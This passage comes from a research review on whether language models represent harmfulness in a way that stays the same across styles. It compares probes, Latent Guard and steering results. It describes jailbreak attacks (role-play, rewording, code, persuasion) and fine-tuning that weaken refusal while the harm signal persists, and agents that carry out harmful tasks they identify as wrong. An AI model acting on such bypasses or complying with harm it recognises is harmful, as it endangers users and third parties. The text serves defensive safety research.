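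That last result fits the view poorly in two ways. First, rewording is the closest of the three to a change of style, and the harmfulness signal failed under it, though part of the drop would be correct if the rewriting also toned down what the request asks for, as it can. Second, the refusal signal was active, which should have led to a refusal if the template token represents the model's decision.

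Chua and colleagues also looked for the harmfulness signal in the model's replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. The signal was high again in replies to the role-play and rewording attacks, and moderate in replies to the code attack. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even where it failed to recognise the request. However, a reply that gives harmful help is usually more plainly harmful than the disguised request, so the later signal may come from the text being easier to recognise.

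### Latent Guard

If the harmfulness signal survives an attack that defeats refusal, a separate detector can use it to catch what the model lets through. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard for this purpose. It compares a request's activation h at the last instruction token with the average harmful activation μ⁺ and the average harmless activation μ⁻, in every layer from the token's starting vector (layer 0) to the last layer L:

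score(x) = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

The detector sums over the layers and flags the request if the score is zero or more. According to Mishra and colleagues, who reproduced the recipe, training the detector takes only 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. It is not trained on the text of the attacks.

Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on attacks that had already worked on the host model, and compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, their headline example, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. Across all the attack methods, they describe Latent Guard's performance as comparable to or better than Llama Guard's.

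The persuasion cases were all harmful, so the 75% is a detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms on harmless requests with the same persuasive framing. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and report that Latent Guard did especially well on them, but these were plain requests without any attack. Mishra and colleagues later included reworded harmless requests in their test and got the much weaker result described earlier.

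### Training a model out of refusing

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, offers another way to remove refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. (Their forum post says at one point that the fine-tuned model still views these instructions as harmless, evidently a slip for "harmful".)

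Refusal can also weaken unintentionally. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on five ordinary datasets such as everyday instructions and school mathematics. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Cao and colleagues had trained probes for harmfulness on the original models, and they applied these unchanged to every fine-tuned version. This tested whether the information was still in the same place in the activations, which new probes would not have shown.

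Separation here is the difference between the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of scores within the two groups. The table shows it as a share of the original model's separation.

| | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Median separation kept, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median separation kept, refusal not weakened | 1.01 | 0.87 |
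| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |

The harmfulness signal at the end of the request was as clear as before, even in a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those of the requests the model complied with had moved furthest. Across the 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the remaining separation between harmful and harmless requests was −0.87 at the end of the template and 0.16 at the end of the request. Harmful requests were still ranked above harmless ones almost perfectly at both positions, so AUROC alone would not have shown most of the change.

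This is strong evidence that a model can lose refusals without losing the harm signal, but much weaker evidence that the signal is about harm. Fine-tuning changes the model but not the wording of the test requests, so a probe that detected typical harmful wording could survive just as well. A control by Cao and colleagues supports this caution, because a frozen probe for whether a request was long or short also kept its separation at the instruction token, with a median of 0.99. Their harmless requests also came from everyday instruction datasets, which made them easy to distinguish from the harmful ones.

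### Saying that something is wrong and doing it anyway

Researchers find a similar gap between recognition and action when they ask models directly. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and they carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful tasks. In 81–89% of those cases, the same model said it should stop when shown the same pages and asked. Asking the question at the final confirmation lowered harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points for agents without a reasoning step and 11.5 points for those with one.

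The gap between recognising harm and acting on it varies widely by subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), the share of cases in which a model identified a harm as wrong and still gave guidance ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance.

These results fit the view, but asking a model about harm can also prompt a judgement it would not otherwise have made. In *SEAM*, 98.8% of the harmful runs without a reasoning step contained no mention of the fact that made the task harmful. The same concern applies to the reply-inversion task, which asks about harm outright. It shows that the harmfulness direction affects the answer when the model has to answer a question about harm, but not how much the direction matters when nobody asks.

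### The prediction for new styles

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request written in prose but answers the same request written as a poem. If the view is right, the harmfulness score at the last instruction token should be about as high for the poem as for the prose, and well above the score for a harmless poem. The refusal score at the last template token should be lower for the poem than for the prose. If the poem's harmfulness score is also lower, at the level of harmless requests, the model has failed to recognise the harm. If harmless poems score as high as harmful ones, the high score is due to the verse.

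The four-group experiment cannot test this view because all its requests were plainly worded. Of the attacks Zhao and colleagues studied, persuasion comes closest to testing it, but persuasion changes the framing of a request and may not change its style.

If models recognise harm in every style, developers need only strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. Chua and colleagues trained models so that their harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests, which cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 4.67. But they had to train on the model's replies as well as the requests, because some attacks suppressed the harmfulness signal in the request entirely, leaving no recognition there to link to refusal.

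Consistent with this view, Aziz and colleagues attribute failures in low-resource languages to how models act on harmfulness rather than how they represent it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) similarly found that English and Indic languages share much the same harmfulness direction in a model's middle layers, while refusal forms later and less evenly.

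## The view that probes detect typical wording, not harm

Critics of probing argue that a good part of the harmfulness signal reflects the phrasing and vocabulary common in collections of harmful prompts, rather than harm itself. In their view, this is why probes miss harmful requests with unusual wording and flag harmless ones that are worded like typical harmful prompts. The signal survives fine-tuning and is independent of refusals, but neither finding shows that it represents harm.

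### Failure on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. On held-out prompts from the same two sets, the probes were right at least 98% of the time.

The probes mostly failed on harmful prompts from datasets they weren't trained on. Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, with Alpaca as the harmless set, caught at most 15% of the prompts in AdvBench and in HarmBench, both collections of harmful requests. One caught none of the HarmBench prompts. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval, another harmful dataset, caught between 10.5% and 43.4%.

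Part of the reason may be grammatical. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would score very well on held-out prompts from its training sets but classify most of AdvBench as harmless.

These figures are also detection rates at a single threshold, which can be low even when a probe ranks requests well. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured ranking instead. Probes applied unchanged to prompts from an external source had an AUROC of 0.873–0.886, compared with 0.607 for a text baseline transferred the same way. This suggests that probes can learn more than vocabulary, and that what they learn can transfer to a new source even if their thresholds don't.

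In the first of their three studies, Wang and colleagues compared their probes with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses only how often words and short sequences of words occur. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so the words alone are nearly enough to predict the label in these datasets. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, made the same criticism of many publicly available safety datasets. On some of them, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached a nearly perfect AUROC with 32 labelled examples. These results don't prove that probes rely on the words, but they do mean that high accuracy on such data isn't evidence that a probe uses anything else.

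### Harmless prompts in harmful form

The second study by Wang and colleagues examined more directly what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o "clean" each harmful prompt by replacing the dangerous content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then gave the cleaned prompts to probes trained on the originals. In the third study, GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure.

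The table shows accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. For cleaned prompts the right answer is "harmless".

| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

With Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions, in place of Alpaca, accuracy for Gemma fell from 100% to 27.5%, so the probe called nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts harmful. (Wang and colleagues write at one point that a probe that understood harm should do worse on cleaned prompts. It should in fact do just as well, and their paraphrasing test makes sense only on that reading.)

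They blame the false alarms on two cues, instructional phrasing and trigger words. They blame instructional phrasing because the false alarms mostly disappeared when the same harmless content had a different sentence structure. They blame trigger words because the probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

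The evidence for phrasing has two weaknesses. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resemble the harmful words in sound or form, such as "book" for "bomb". Some cleaned prompts therefore read like the original with a typo, and a careful reader might be suspicious of them too. The test also uses only harmless content, so it measures false alarms but not how often the probes would miss a harmful request rephrased in the same way, which matters more for invariance.

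The evidence that probes respond to trigger words depends heavily on the probe. Schwarz applied a different kind of probe to the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and it flagged at most 1.2% of them in any of five models. However, Mishra and colleagues give an example that counts against the claim that models recognise harm at the last instruction token. When a user asked for synonyms for "murder" in an essay, Llama 3 8B handled the figurative use of the word and answered normally, but Latent Guard flagged the request at the last instruction token, though not at the last template token.

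Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca missed most of AdvBench even at later layers. Across three models, the probes caught 23–33% of it from the first layer, 32–46% from a middle layer and 34–43% from the last layer. Results were about the same for base models, which have had no instruction tuning. But the best layer may depend on how difficult the comparison is, since Balani and Panda found that probes for hard negatives worked best at substantially later layers than probes for easy ones.

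### Requests on the same topic

Holding the topic fixed separates harm more cleanly from what usually accompanies it. Schwarz did this with 450 pairs of requests, in four sets. In each pair, one request asks for an action that would enable harm, and the other asks for legitimate work on the same topic, such as research, content moderation or authorised defence. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one himself. He did not label a request harmful for dangerous vocabulary alone.

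He computed a harmfulness direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests in each of five models. For each component of the activation he took the highest value over all tokens, a method he adapted from Llorente-Saguer. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of a further 100 AdvBench requests, and then changed nothing. On a broad test, with other AdvBench requests against the harmless half of XSTest, AUROC was 0.996–0.999. On his main set of 70 pairs it was far lower:

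| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (refusal modified) | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (refusal modified) | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

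The last three columns are counts out of 70. Some later papers quote an AUROC of 0.59–0.69 for these pairs, apparently from an earlier version. The detectors blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests, though the same thresholds blocked almost nothing in XSTest. For two of the models, Schwarz used versions whose refusal behaviour other people had modified after training. Their results are similar to those of the other models, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the modification.

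A better threshold helps only partly. Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, and the average of the two error rates was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca data made the opposite mistake at their own thresholds, blocking at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Results on the other three sets of pairs were similar to those on the main set.

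However, the harmful request in a pair scored higher 83–93% of the time, as shown in the column for pairs in the right order. The score does respond to the difference in what the user is asking for, but this effect is small compared with other influences.

A simple model shows how good order within pairs can go with a poor AUROC. Let the two members of a pair share a part u of their scores, which depends on topic and form, and let the harmful one gain an extra d. Each request also has its own noise, e or e′:

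harmless: s = u + e

harmful: s = u + d + e′

Comparing the two members of one pair cancels u. AUROC mostly compares requests from different pairs, where u differs. If u and the noise follow normal distributions with variances σᵤ² and σₑ², then

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(d / √(2σₑ²))

AUROC ≈ Φ(d / √(2σₑ² + 2σᵤ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Llama, the values of 0.829 and 0.701 imply that σᵤ² is a little over twice σₑ². For Qwen 2.5 32B, it is slightly smaller than σₑ². So in Llama especially, what a request shares with its legitimate partner moves the score a great deal.

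Schwarz tested how much the pairing mattered by matching each harmful request with a random legitimate one from the same broad category. In Llama, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 83% to 71%. In the other models it fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, and the smallest fall, in Qwen 2.5 32B, was borderline significant.

### How topic gets into the direction

The usual training data make this mixture hard to avoid. Nearly every AdvBench request concerns a dangerous topic, and hardly any Alpaca request does. The difference between their means therefore contains two effects:

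m₁ − m₀ = a + t

Here t is the change from an ordinary topic to a dangerous one, and a is the change from a legitimate request to a harmful one on the same topic. Both changes increase the projection onto this direction, and if a and t are at right angles, each contributes in proportion to its squared length. If t is twice as long as a, moving to a dangerous topic raises the score four times as much as making the request harmful. A legitimate request about malware then lies four fifths of the way from an everyday request to a harmful one, so a threshold low enough to catch most harmful requests will easily catch it too.

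This would explain why Schwarz's thresholds blocked so little of XSTest. A question about killing a Python process contains an alarming word, but its topic is ordinary. In all five models, the middle 80% of scores for the legitimate requests in his pairs lay entirely above the middle 80% for harmless XSTest prompts. Length may account for some of that shift. His requests have 20 to 38 words, while XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, and taking the highest value over more tokens can change the score. A shift common to all the pairs would not explain the errors that remained after he chose new thresholds.

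Matched pairs measure selectivity, or whether a detector responds to harm rather than topic. If a detector fails on them, its direction mixes the two. The activations may still contain a separate harm component, and a direction closer to that component would then separate the pairs.

### What better training data recover

Training on matched pairs removes t, since both members of a pair have the same topic. In three of the models, Schwarz trained classifiers on some of his pairs and tested them on other pairs. The classifiers used the activation at the last token of the request. AUROC was 0.980–0.995 on the test pairs, and 0.930–0.982 when he applied the classifiers unchanged to two of his other sets.

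That looks like a complete answer to the critics until one adds a text baseline. Word-count classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.955:

| AUROC on the 70 pairs | Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | Trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.701–0.893 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word counts | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

The matched pairs evidently still differ in vocabulary, presumably because the legitimate requests use the language of analysis and prevention. They may also differ in form. When Schwarz had another language model check the pairs, it agreed with 94% of his labels but found the same request form in only 72% of its comparisons. A probe's high accuracy after training on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model represents harm itself. Schwarz also found that adding activation scores to a text-only score did not measurably improve predictions.

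In the left-hand column of the table, word counts learned from AdvBench and Alpaca were close to useless on the pairs, while activation probes trained on the same examples did clearly better. The probes therefore use at least some information that a list of typical words does not capture.

Matched training isn't the only way to get a more selective direction. Schwarz also used a broader collection of 4,082 requests, which he had sorted into 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. He fitted one detector by correcting the difference between means for the way activations vary within each class:

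w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

The matrix Σ describes how the components of the activation vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which requests of the same class already differ widely, probably including topic. Without training on any matched pair, this detector ordered all 70 pairs correctly in the three models he tested, with an AUROC of 0.945–0.974. At a threshold set on the broader collection, it caught 94–97% of the harmful requests and blocked 16–26% of the legitimate ones. These results may be optimistic, because he chose this detector for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. The training data, token positions and prompt format changed along with the formula, so the improvement may not be due to the formula alone.

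A probe trained on contrasting prompts written by one group may not work on those written by another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with XSTest, which matches harmless prompts with harmful ones containing the same alarming words. On types of prompt held out of training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878–0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text baseline.

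He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful for other reasons. The probes' scores fell to 0.669–0.840 and the text baseline's to 0.640, so the advantage over the baseline almost disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

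Thresholds also transferred badly here. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

The same confusion arises in detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation were enough to pass the standard test, with an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16% across six models, and the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. But the same data also improved a text-only filter, so here too the gain doesn't show that the probes now detect anything beyond wording.

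Adding harmless examples from the relevant field to the training data may also not be enough. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that score a conversation token by token, for uses such as detecting help with chemical and biological weapons. Experts in those fields use the same terms for legitimate work, and the probes tended to react to isolated terms. False alarms persisted even though an earlier system's training data contained plenty of harmless technical discussion. To keep a single word from triggering an alarm, they require evidence from several parts of the text.

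Another approach uses larger models and more labels. Wu and Wei had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a harmless twin for each harmful request, keeping as many of its words as possible. In one pair, real banknotes become stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing on one side, harmful or harmless, and had later pairs use them on the other, so that single words would not reveal whether a request was harmful.

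Together with five other tasks, this gave them six datasets of up to a million examples each. With plenty of labels, the probe's error, which they define as 1 − AUROC, fell with model size N on every task, following a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

The constants differ between tasks. For judging whether statements are true, the task they analyse most closely, α is 0.22 in the Qwen2.5 models, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 14%. The law also holds for harmful requests and their twins, which is good evidence that activations carry the distinction and that it becomes easier to read in larger models. However, a probe trained on a million labels can learn much that a direction fitted to 200 examples can't.

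### Asking the model to classify the request first

Models seem to represent more about these requests than standard probes extract. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were safe, the answers were correct 96.5–100% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding, so their criticism is compatible with the claim that models recognise harm in many wordings. Their test is weak evidence, though, because it used Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where wording alone is a strong clue to whether a prompt is harmful.

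Schwarz's pairs are a harder test. He showed Qwen 2.5 32B both members of 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. Its answer was correct in 97.7% of presentations, while the usual harmfulness score from the same model put 87.4% of those pairs in the right order. Comparing two requests is easier than judging one alone, but the gap suggests that the score misses some information about harm that the model can compute.

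Prompted probing tries to capture this. One adds an instruction after the user's request and reads the activation at the end of that instruction, when the model has had a reason to judge the request. Tillman and Mossing showed in 2025 that this helped on a version of GPT-4o. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, examined which part of the instruction matters, using three open models and 13 datasets. They trained on all but one dataset at a time and tested on the one left out. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with no added text, in percentage points:

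| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |

Asking for a classification helped on most datasets, but meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as real ones. Real labels mattered more at a strict threshold. In Llama, at a 1% false-alarm rate, they raised the share of attacks caught by 19.6 points, while meaningless labels lowered it by 8.4 points.

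In Gemma, without added text, the directions from harmless to malicious prompts were nearly at right angles for different sources of attacks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding an instruction to classify raised the similarity to 0.90. A direction computed from the other sources then separated harmless from malicious prompts in the remaining source with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. Added text that didn't ask for classification raised the AUROC by about as much, so some of the effect comes from reading the activation at a later, uniform position. In Llama and Qwen, a direction computed this way already worked well without added text.

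These results show that the readout can be improved and that weak transfer between datasets is partly due to where and when one reads the activation. They don't show that the improved probe detects harm, and David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that it does. Many of their harmless prompts were ordinary chat and instructions, so their test provides little evidence about legitimate requests on dangerous topics. As in the reply-inversion task, the added instruction may also cause the model to make a judgement it would not otherwise have made.

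### Topic and phrasing react differently to style

Besides harm, the two main things a probe might be detecting are typical phrasing and dangerous topics, which lead to different predictions when a request changes style. Rewriting a typical AdvBench instruction as verse removes its usual phrasing but keeps its topic. A probe that relies on phrasing should therefore miss a harmful request in verse, while a probe that follows topic could give a poem about malware the same high score as the prose version in every layer where the model represents the topic.

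A probe score that stays constant across styles does not refute the critics, because the probe may be detecting the topic, which also stays constant. Testing for this requires four versions of each item: a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, each in prose and in verse. A probe that detects harmfulness should separate the harmful requests from the legitimate ones by about the same margin in both styles, whereas one that detects topic would give all four versions similar scores.

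## The view that there is no single harmfulness direction

A third view is that a model has no single harmfulness representation whose invariance to style could be tested, or at least that nobody has isolated one. The direction researchers get when they read harmfulness from a model's activations depends on which layer and tokens they use and which examples they compare. One of these directions might be invariant to style while another is not.

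### Harm is readable in almost every model

Llorente-Saguer studied twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). In each family he used a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version of the tuned model with refusal removed. The directions he fitted had an average AUROC of 0.982 on new prompts, and no model scored below 0.970. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two harmful datasets he did not use for fitting, the average was at least 0.961.

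Removing refusal made almost no difference, although AUROC fell by 0.007 in Qwen2.5, more than the maximum of 0.003 given in his abstract. Base models did about as well as tuned ones, and the three versions of a model never differed by more than 0.013. The readable signal therefore doesn't require safety training or the ability to refuse.

Part of the explanation is that harmful prompts use distinctive words, and base models represent words too. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes had an AUROC of 0.907–0.944 in three base models and 0.946–0.976 in the aligned models trained from them. A text baseline had an AUROC of 0.834–0.846 on the same prompts, so word choice accounts for much, but not all, of the signal.

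Punctuation may also have helped in an earlier study. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), Llorente-Saguer used no harmful examples to find the direction along which 200 everyday prompts varied most, then flagged any prompt whose last-token activation made an unusual angle with it. This separated AdvBench perfectly from the harmless XSTest prompts in six small Qwen models, although the harmful prompts had unusually large angles in one model family and unusually small ones in the other. He later noticed full stops in AdvBench. If this study kept them, the last token alone would have been enough to identify the harmful prompts. In the later study, where he stripped punctuation, methods that used no harmful examples stayed below 0.78, though he had also changed how he combined the tokens.

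### Seventy-three degrees

Llorente-Saguer turned each prompt into a single vector either by reading the last token or by max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each component across the prompt's tokens. He tried both methods with and without the chat template. In the four instruction-tuned models with the template, the max-pooled and last-token directions in the same layer were 73 degrees apart on average.

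The two harm directions are 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.29. Moving one unit along one direction therefore raises the projection on the other by only 0.29. Two random directions in these models would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so the harm directions are much more similar than chance would predict, but most of each is orthogonal to the other.

He then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. The table shows averages over the four models.

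| Activations | AUROC before removal | AUROC after removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, with template | 0.993 | 0.713 |
| Max-pooled, with template | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Max-pooled, without template | 0.981 | 0.978 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.780 for what appears to be the same last-token test. Removing the direction that the last-token reading depended on left max-pooled detection intact. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the procedure, which is not necessarily the feature the model uses.

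He also concludes that within each procedure the signal is concentrated along one direction, because refitting on the same kind of activations worked so much worse. That inference is weaker, because almost any data would give this result. The direction he removed is the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Without it, the two groups of fitting prompts have equal means, m₁′ = m₀′, so for every new direction w

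w · m₁′ − w · m₀′ = 0

and no direction can give the harmful prompts a higher average score. A model with dozens of separate harm features would show the same drop.

One objection to the angle is that the two procedures read different tokens. Refusal forms at the last template token, and Llorente-Saguer identifies the direction there with the refusal direction from earlier work. The 73 degrees might then be the angle between harm and refusal, as Zhao and colleagues would predict, and would be little evidence about harm alone. Max-pooling also produces a vector that may not be the activation of any token. If two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the result is (3, 3).

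Another of his comparisons avoids both problems by keeping the tokens and the pooling fixed. He scored each prompt by the angle between its activation and a fitted direction, which ignores the activation's length. The average AUROC was 0.962, and this direction also lay about 73 degrees from the mean-difference direction. Changing only how he fitted and scored the direction therefore produced a very different one.

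### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Different harms might also have different directions. *Death by a Thousand Directions* trains a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from weapons to employment scams, using ten harmful prompts per probe and ten Alpaca prompts as harmless examples. It mainly studies Llama 3.1 8B and applies the probes to the outputs of attention heads, which worked better in these experiments than the residual stream.

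They then looked for the single direction that captures the most of the 55 probe vectors' combined squared length. In every layer but one, this direction captured at least 95%. A typical probe therefore has a cosine of about √0.95 ≈ 0.97 with it, an angle of roughly 13 degrees. This suggests, despite the paper's title, that one direction nearly covers all 55 harms.

The shared harmless examples weaken that conclusion. Let cₖ be the average activation for harm k, c̄ the average over all the harms, and b the average for Alpaca. The direction for harm k is then roughly

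cₖ − b = (c̄ − b) + (cₖ − c̄)

and the first term is the same for every k. It will dominate if prompts about crime and abuse in general differ greatly from everyday instructions. The small differences between probes also had little to do with the kind of harm, since grouping the probes by similarity did not reproduce the dataset's broader categories. The category differences that Park and colleagues found are better evidence on this point, because their harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic.

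After removing each probe's direction, the researchers trained new probes that were about 87% accurate, compared with 90% for the original probes. This need not contradict Llorente-Saguer's result, because a probe's weights usually differ from the difference between means. Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves some of that difference for the next probe to find.

Interventions on the dominant direction gave mixed results. Removing it from five layers of Llama raised the share of safe replies to 100 harmful requests only from 89% to 91%, and removing all 55 directions had no greater effect. Steering subtracted a multiple of the dominant direction while keeping the activation's length unchanged. This nearly eliminated harmful replies but slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. It also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2 7B, the attack succeeded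 every time with or without steering.

If the dominant direction points from harmless to harmful, this differs from what the reply-inversion results would suggest, since subtracting Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction made harmful requests look harmless. Both directions separate harmful from harmless prompts, but they seem to affect the model differently.

### Several directions, one computation

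Two directions far apart may still carry the same judgement. Suppose harm shifts two components of an activation, each with its own independent noise:

| Component | Gap between harmful and harmless means | Spread within each group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The difference between the means is (3, 0.9), which is about 73 degrees from the second component's axis. If the scores are normally distributed, the mean-difference direction has an AUROC of 0.989 and the second component alone has 0.983. The second component does nearly as well despite its smaller gap because it has less noise. The angle would be the same whether an earlier layer computed a single estimate of harm and added it to both components or two separate processes produced them.

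Experiments across layers give some support to the idea of a single computation. Park and colleagues added the category-specific remainders, which are orthogonal to the general harmfulness direction, to the activations of harmless requests in one layer at a time. In later layers, most of the remainders brought the activations closer to the general direction than random orthogonal vectors did. Later layers can therefore convert a signal that looks unrelated to general harmfulness into a signal of general harmfulness.

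The harmfulness direction also stays largely the same when it is computed from some other tokens. Chua and colleagues computed one direction from requests and another from replies in Llama 3.1 8B, and the two were still aligned at layer 27. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise reports one mechanism shared across kinds of harm, but this finding is about how models write harmful text and may not apply to how they recognise a harmful request.

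### Why steering with one direction works

The third view also has to explain why adding a single direction changed the model's judgement in the reply-inversion task. An added vector can do this if later layers respond to any part of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, express the argument with a linear approximation. Adding αv to an activation changes the model's output by about

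Δo ≈ αJv

where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each component. Any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 has no effect to this approximation, so v and v + v₀ steer equally well. Whenever such vectors exist, infinitely many directions have the same effect.

Their experiments, on traits such as formality and sentiment, are less convincing than the algebra. Two sentiment vectors in Llama had similar effects even though they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), which suggests that neither changed the sentiment much.

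Research on refusal provides better evidence. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6, yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to induce or suppress safety refusals in two models, but that several distinct directions worked about equally well.

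Removing a direction shows differences that adding one does not. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety refusal direction, safety refusals almost disappeared, but the refusal rate for the non-safety categories stayed at roughly 0.3–0.5. The reply-inversion results therefore show that Zhao and colleagues' direction can change a judgement about harm, but they do not show that it is the only direction that can.

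The best direction for detection may also differ from the best one for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio (2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*) found that directions from logistic regression were best for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while differences between means were best for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

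*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. The features most aligned with a truth probe had about a 12% overlap with the features that most influenced the model's answers. Removing features that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe. If the same is true of harmfulness, a probe's score could change with style while the features the model uses stay constant, or the other way round.

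### What a claim about invariance has to specify

A claim about whether harmfulness is invariant to style is incomplete without the layer, the token position, the pooling rule and the examples that defined the direction. The choice of tokens alone can reverse a conclusion, as shown by the contrast between the two token positions in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models. When they averaged over all the request's tokens, every fine-tuned model kept 90% to 102% of the original separation.

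Even at a fixed position, the harm-direction score may depend on which word is there. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the scores in 71 of 75 training runs. A poem and its prose version often end in different words, which could shift the score for reasons unrelated to verse.

The harm direction can also differ between versions of the same model. In Gemma-3, Llorente-Saguer found an angle of 73 degrees between the max-pooled harm directions of the base and instruction-tuned models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, he could detect only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model using the base model's direction, compared with 75.1% using the tuned model's own. In the other three families, the angle was between 17 and 39 degrees, and the base model's direction still worked well.

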